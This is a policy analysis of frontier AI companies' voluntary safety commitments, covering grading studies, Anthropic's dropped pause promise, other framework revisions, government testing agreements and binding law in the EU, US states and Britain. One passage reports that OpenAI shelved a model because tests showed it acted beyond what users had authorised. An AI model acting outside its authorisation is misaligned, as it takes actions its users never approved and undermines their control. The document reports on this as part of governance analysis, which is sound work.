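A company can keep the Seoul commitments without a capability threshold, because they allow it to use another kind of threshold. The gaps on halting are more serious, because companies promised at Seoul to stop both development and deployment if they could not reduce the risk enough. Of the twelve frameworks, only those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have conditions for stopping both. Those six companies are fewer than a third of the signatories, and Anthropic rewrote its policy two months after METR's comparison.

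METR recorded whether an element was present but not how firm it was. In a study at SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how firm the commitments were. They scored the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risks. Wording such as "we will" scored higher than "we may consider". Two researchers gave the initial scores, two more reviewed them, and the team published its reasons for each one.

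The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere 8%. But the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop risk management. A framework could score 20% and still contain everything the company promised at Seoul. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, which may be a more useful figure. Each of those practices was already in some company's framework, so most companies could have promised a good deal more.

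SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. This may have biased the graders, or G42 may have had advice from people who knew what the graders would look for.

Some of the criteria, including measurable thresholds, are close to the Seoul text. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on measurable thresholds because they used vague phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI was more exact about AI that improves AI. One of its thresholds is a model that, for several months, produces a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

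No company scored above 50% on the promise to stop. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI each scored 50%, with different weaknesses. Meta would stop only if a model "uniquely" enabled a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's product already posed might not count. xAI wrote in its framework that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Companies did better at describing who decides whether a model goes ahead and on what basis, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%.

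These grades cover what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than that. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which grades companies on safety more broadly, also found a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practice.

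The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first again and Mistral AI last. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. They relied mostly on public material and on a survey that four of the nine companies did not answer. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns.

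*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, reports higher scores, but for different promises. It uses 30 yes-or-no indicators to assess whether sixteen companies had kept the commitments the White House announced from 2023 onwards, counting only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 54%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, though a company may have good security that it does not describe in public.

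| Graders | What they graded | Companies | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | The Seoul promise, component by component | 16 | Anthropic, B- | Six companies, F |
| Stelling and colleagues | Frameworks, by the standards of other industries | 12 | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute, summer 2026 | Safety practices in general | 9 | Anthropic, C+ | DeepSeek, Mistral AI and xAI, failing |
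| Wang and colleagues | The White House commitments | 16 | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |

OpenAI scored 83% in Wang and colleagues' study and 33% in Stelling and colleagues' because the two graded differently. The first gave full credit for an indicator once it found sufficient evidence, while the second gave partial credit according to how detailed and firm a promise was. Only The Midas Project graded companies directly against the Seoul text, and it did so when several frameworks were new.

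### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, found the same promise in later versions up to 2.2. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains an unconditional promise to pause.

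The main reason, given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would also fall behind in safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

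In a post published with the policy, Anthropic (2026) added three difficulties it had met in practice:

- Test results were often ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial as well. The results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.
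- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some safeguards might be impossible for one company. A report by the research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that any developer of a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The company itself plans security research, detailed logs of its AI development, checks on how its models behave, and public risk reports with outside review. It says it cannot guarantee by itself that AI this advanced will be safe.

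In exchange, Anthropic promised outsiders more information through a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals that it will grade itself on. It also made some commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

The Seoul preamble, which AGORA reproduces, allows companies to revise their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons. Anthropic published its reasons at length. The ambiguity of the tests is a scientific reason, but Anthropic also cited competition and politics, which are not scientific.

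Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy makes part of its promise to stop depend on competitors. The Seoul clause on stopping has no exception for a company whose rivals carry on. This change goes further than raising a threshold. If Anthropic had decided that a certain biological capability was less dangerous than it once thought, it could have raised its threshold and still promised to stop there.

Anthropic can reply that it signed the Seoul commitments separately and that rewriting its own policy did not cancel them. It promised at Seoul not to develop or release a model whose remaining risk it judged intolerable, and nobody has shown that it did. It could also define "intolerable" by how much risk its model adds to what competitors have already created. The commitments allow this definition, but it would make the promise protect the public much less.

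People disagreed about whether the change was a betrayal. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. The warning is a fair defence of a change to Anthropic's own policy, but a weaker defence of a departure from the Seoul promise, which the company made alongside fifteen others and two governments announced.

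### Other companies' revisions

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, which the reviewers called "moving the goalposts", Axios reported in July 2026.

xAI's case got less attention but is in some ways more troubling. According to Stelling and colleagues, its February 2025 draft had specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version that August. In July it had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. The company also replaced a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give vetted outsiders or government agencies fuller versions of its publications. The draft was all xAI had published when the Seoul deadline passed. If xAI says the draft never bound it, then it missed the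 deadline. Otherwise, it removed thresholds that one of its models had already crossed.

Google DeepMind made smaller changes. One of its thresholds had been a model that substantially accelerated AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. The next version compared the pace only with "historical rates", which is harder to check. The company also began allowing itself to weigh a model's risk against what competitors had released.

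Clauses about competitors are now fairly common, and Anthropic had one before version 3.0. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues worry that risk could escalate if every company reasons this way. If one company releases a model that gives some help with a dangerous virus, a second can release a slightly more helpful one because it adds little to the existing risk, and the first can respond in the same way. After several such steps, both companies are selling models that neither would have released at the start.

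Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic for explaining its changes, since they found no comparable justification for those at xAI and Google DeepMind. METR's *Published company policies* lists four further versions of Anthropic's policy since February 2026, the latest numbered 3.4.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI, which had signed the Seoul pledge, shelved its finished model GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests showed that it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. The pledge was meant to get companies to hold back models when they found safety problems like this.

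It is less clear that the pledge led to this. The pledge applies when a model reaches a risk threshold, and OpenAI's reported explanation concerns the model's behaviour and does not mention a threshold. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR compared in December 2025, the main thresholds covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model that ignores its limits is more dangerous in all of these areas, but ignoring limits had no threshold of its own.

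OpenAI also had ordinary business reasons to hold the model back. Customers do not want an AI agent to take unapproved actions on their systems, so a developer might delay such a product even if it had never signed anything. OpenAI did not stop development for long either, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

The thresholds leave OpenAI considerable room to decide what to release. It released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions, although the model had reached the highest level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. The framework allows a release at that level if the safeguards reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, "including accepting residual risks". A fault with no threshold of its own apparently prevented the release of the later model.

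Anthropic's conduct in 2026 was just as hard to predict from its policy. In April, less than two months after dropping its promise to pause, it decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Neither company's written promise was a very good guide to which models it would hold back, though the promises may still have affected how staff argued about those decisions.

### What companies disclose about government testing

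At Seoul, companies also agreed to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models. The frameworks mostly explain this poorly. Stelling and colleagues scored them on whether they specify what information a company will share with governments and other companies, and seven of the twelve got 25% or less.

G42 and Anthropic scored highest, with 90% each. G42 promised more detailed information to the United Arab Emirates, its home government under the Seoul commitments. In the version the researchers graded, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protection than its standard, and to share worrying findings about weapons with AI safety institutes. Google DeepMind listed the kinds of information it would share but named only "appropriate government authorities" as the recipients.

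OpenAI scored 10%, because its framework mentioned working with governments without specifying what it would tell them. In practice it discloses more than most companies, including UK AISI's findings in its system cards. In the summer of 2026 the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of the range of outsiders it works with, which its framework barely mentions.

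Companies are least forthcoming when a government institute has not tested a model before release, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mythos 5.1. The words "if at all" in the Seoul text seem to mean that companies should disclose this, and one sentence in a system card would be enough.

Even when a company reports an outside test, readers usually depend on the company's own summary. None of the twelve companies promised in its framework to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and all scored zero on that criterion. UK AISI publishes some of its results itself, so the public can sometimes compare them with the company's summary.

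## Whether a promise without legal force can bind

Neither summit text is a treaty or a contract, so no court could have ordered Google to hand over Gemini 2.5 Pro for testing before launch, or Anthropic to keep its promise to pause. But the legal tests for treaties and contracts are looser than many people assume, and courts have sometimes held governments to the minutes of a meeting and companies to an advertisement.

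### What a treaty or a contract would have needed

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law. Companies cannot be parties to a treaty, so the Seoul commitments, which companies made, are not treaties. In 1952 the International Court of Justice applied the same principle when it treated an oil concession that Iran had granted to a British company as a contract rather than a treaty.

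The Bletchley testing statement does involve states, and its modest title would not determine whether it is legally binding. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between foreign ministers were a binding agreement because they listed commitments the governments had accepted, even though Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to make one. In 1978, by contrast, the court found that a joint communiqué by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers did not oblige them to bring a dispute before it. The Bletchley statement is much closer to the communiqué, since Britain issued it as chair and the governments mostly "recognise" and "plan" in it.

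A state can also bind itself without an agreement. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because France had intended them to be binding. A statement that governments "will plan to" share test results shows much less intent to be bound.

A contract in English law needs definite terms, an intention to create legal relations, and something given in exchange. A public announcement can meet these conditions. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a company advertised a £100 payment to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. The court made it pay, partly because it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show it was serious. But English courts have refused to enforce a business agreement that the parties described as an honourable pledge. The companies at Seoul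 called their commitments voluntary, so a court would probably not enforce them either.

| What a binding text needs | Bletchley testing statement | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to be bound | Governments and companies "recognised" and "acknowledged" | Companies called the commitments voluntary |
| Definite terms | No clause on access, no deadline | One deadline; each company sets its own thresholds |
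| Parties able to sue | A host's summary without signatories | No government or customer on the other side |
| Something in exchange (contracts only) | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

A binding pledge would not have been hard to draft. A company could have promised UK AISI access to every model above a stated size, 30 days before release and with safeguards removed, in return for confidential findings. It could also have agreed to let English courts settle disputes. Getting companies to accept such terms would have been much harder, since they had just refused to hand over their model weights.

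### Other ways to hold a company to its word

A company that breaks a promise can lose the trust of customers, staff and officials even if nobody can sue, but only if they find out. Outsiders took five months to learn that Britain had received Gemini 2.5 Pro after its release.

A false public statement is riskier. American law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2014 the messaging app Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by promising that their messages would disappear. A company that advertised a government safety test that never took place would run a similar risk, and investors might also be able to sue.

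A company that announces a plan and later abandons it is harder to hold liable, unless it never meant to carry out the plan or kept advertising it after abandoning it. Courts also tend to dismiss vague statements of good intentions as ordinary corporate talk, which gives lawyers a reason to keep safety promises vague. Who made the statement also matters, and the clearest descriptions of what companies promised at Bletchley came from the British government.

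Governments are also customers, and a purchase contract could supply what the summit texts lack. A defence ministry could refuse to buy a model unless its developer had let a government institute test it before release, and could sue if the developer had not. But a government can also use its buying power to press a developer to weaken its safeguards. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to lower its guardrails on autonomous weapons. A federal judge called the move "Orwellian".

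The threat of stricter laws can make companies keep voluntary promises. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) found that American companies cut toxic emissions faster in states where environmental groups had more members, which made new laws a more credible threat. Something similar may have happened with AI in May 2026. Tom's Hardware noted that reports of a possible mandatory review of new models came out one day before three companies agreed to voluntary tests. The companies must have been negotiating for longer than a day, so the reports can't be the whole explanation.

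### The case for and against soft law

Legal scholars call instruments like the summit texts soft law. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, measure how "hard" an arrangement is by whether it obliges the parties, how precise it is, and whether a third party can interpret and apply it. The Bletchley statement scores low on all three. The Seoul commitments are more precise, at least about what a safety framework should contain, but they leave interpretation to the companies.

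Abbott and Snidal see soft law as more than failed hard law. Governments can agree on it faster, try out an approach before they know whether it works, and include companies, which cannot sign treaties. Soft law can also become binding later. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking regulators, published standards for bank capital that had no legal force, and more than a hundred countries later adopted them. This was roughly the hope for AI testing, since some participants at Bletchley expected the voluntary commitments to need a legal basis eventually.

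But the regulators behind the bank standards could already inspect and punish banks. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, a code without such backing. The American chemical industry adopted it after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which a gas leak killed thousands of people in India. Members did not reduce their pollution faster than other companies, and seem to have improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation without sanctions can attract companies that want the reputation without doing the work.

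Short and Toffel (2010) give a more mixed answer in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*. They found that American industrial sites that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them closely. If this applies to AI, voluntary testing should work best where inspectors can visit without the company's permission. UK AISI has the expertise to inspect but needs that permission.

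Companies can also rewrite soft law themselves. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covered models that could "significantly help" certain groups make and use them. In April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its new model met this wording "under a very literal reading", though it did not think the model posed the risk the threshold was meant to capture. It rewrote the threshold the next month. Anthropic may have been right about the risk, and a bad threshold is worth correcting, but if the threshold had been law, the company would have had to persuade someone else before changing it.

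### The American agreements

The agreements that the American institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 come closer to contracts than either summit text. Under these memoranda of understanding, the institute would receive major new models before and after release, and the companies would get feedback on safety in exchange.

In May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI Action Plan. The arrangement therefore survived a change of government, but on changed terms.

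Some of those terms are public. Developers often give the institute versions with reduced or no safeguards. Officials from across government may join the evaluations, including in classified settings, and a task force of experts from several agencies provides feedback. By May the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The agreements also cover assessments after release, so that figure is not a count of pre-release tests alone.

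The announcement does not specify which models a company must submit, how long the testers get, what happens if they find something dangerous, or on what terms a company can withdraw. Since the agreements are voluntary, a company can presumably stop taking part, but outsiders do not know whether it would have to give notice or a reason.

The government's side is not very secure either. In May the institute had no permanent basis in law, and Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would have given it one. A later administration could close it and leave the companies with nobody to give their models to.

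Tom's Hardware overlooked Meta when it reported that every major American frontier lab was now taking part. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that in June the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for review. Meta was named in the testing statement, but nearly three years after Bletchley it still had no such agreement with the US government.

### A confidential framework and a public accord

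On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to give the federal government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The 30 days is a maximum, so a company could give access the day before launch and still be within it.

The order also called for a testing framework, which the White House finished by its deadline at the start of August. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests cover the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) found in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it.

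CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished in September. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say whether one took place. Sam Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, urged the White House to release the document.

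The number of days of access and the names of the companies taking part can be published even if the tests themselves have to stay secret. Unless these details are published, a company that declines a test loses no public trust, because nobody outside knows that it declined.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, is at least public. The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

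1. The company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and sees that the company fixes the problems.

The third layer goes further than Seoul, where companies only had to explain how outsiders took part, "if at all". But the auditor examines the company's controls rather than testing a particular model before launch, and it need not be a government body. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can apparently choose its own.

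Trump called the accord "morally binding". He also presented it as an alternative to regulation, saying that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. This weakens the threat of regulation, one of the pressures that might otherwise make the companies keep to the accord, although the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

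### What the statutes require

Biden's executive order of October 2023 created a federal duty to report on new models, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. The binding rules now come from the European Union and American states.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks to the public, and report serious incidents. Bello notes that the threshold measures computing power rather than what a model can do, and that the Act's accompanying code of practice lets each company define its own tiers of risk.

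Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Critics of Bletchley wanted these powers, but they are powers to investigate, and a developer does not have to submit each new model and wait for approval. Companies that follow the code send the Commission a report on the model, normally by its launch.

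California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns much of the Seoul text into law. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state.

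Under SB 53, a company that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Under the Seoul commitments, the same failure had no legal consequence. However, the company still writes the framework and can change it if it publishes its reasons within 30 days, so SB 53 would probably not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. The law does make it illegal to ignore such a promise while it remains in the framework.

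New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the state legislature first passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version resembles California's law and requires developers to publish frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

| Law | In force | Must developers submit models to a government before release? | What it provides instead |
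|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2026 | No | The company's own tests, then possible inspection |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | No | Disclosure before release and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | Disclosure and incident reports |

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework has become law in California and soon will in New York. Neither state has made law of Bletchley's central idea, that someone outside the company should test a model before its public release. Legislators may have found frameworks easier because a court can check whether a document exists and whether a company followed it. A duty to submit models for testing would require a testing body with enough staff to avoid delaying every launch.

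### Britain without a power to compel

Britain did the most to promote testing before release but still has no law requiring it. Labour repeated its election promise in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the government's legislative plans. That November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill the following year would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding, but the government did not introduce one.

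UK AISI still depends on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026. They cited a dispute that autumn over American models, which interrupted British access for 17 days.

Calls for legislation grew during the year. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports that in September members of the House of Lords asked for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. These powers could limit the damage once a system was running, but they would not give testers access to a model before its release.

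*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee found that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a risk.

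The House of Commons select committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from UK AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit a release, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and UK AISI would supply the evidence. This would largely answer the Tony Blair Institute's objection to making UK AISI a regulator, though companies might still be guarded with testers if the regulator could act on their findings.

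The government has been more cautious. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

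A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services such as hospitals and power supplies. Accounts of the amendment differ widely:

- Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that ministers would have broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests, and impose sanctions if they refused.
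- Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described its purpose as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow.
- Miller, in *Cyber security*, wrote after a Commons debate that it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Asked for an example, the minister said that he might have to reply in writing.

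Smith and Miller were both writing opinion pieces, and Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he has an interest in stricter rules, but his account fits the government's stated purpose better. The bill also lets regulators impose security duties on critical suppliers, and Smith argues this could cover a developer whose model an energy company uses. Even on her reading, ministers could demand a test, but companies would not automatically have to submit every new model before release. On 1 December, IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as upcoming.

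Britain could also lose access to new models if it adopted stricter rules. Smith cites GovAI research which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Britain had no frontier AI law, so its delays must have had other causes, but the higher EU figure makes the concern seem reasonable. Parliament's reach is also limited, because most leading developers are based in the United States and China. If Parliament required a company to give UK AISI a model while the White House was asking it to wait, the company might launch in Britain later.

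For now, the government is spending more on testing and relying on persuasion. In October it announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a committee of MPs that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which aims, among other things, to let independent experts check how developers manage risks. Meanwhile, he has "asked" the companies to be transparent and is "offering" them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.
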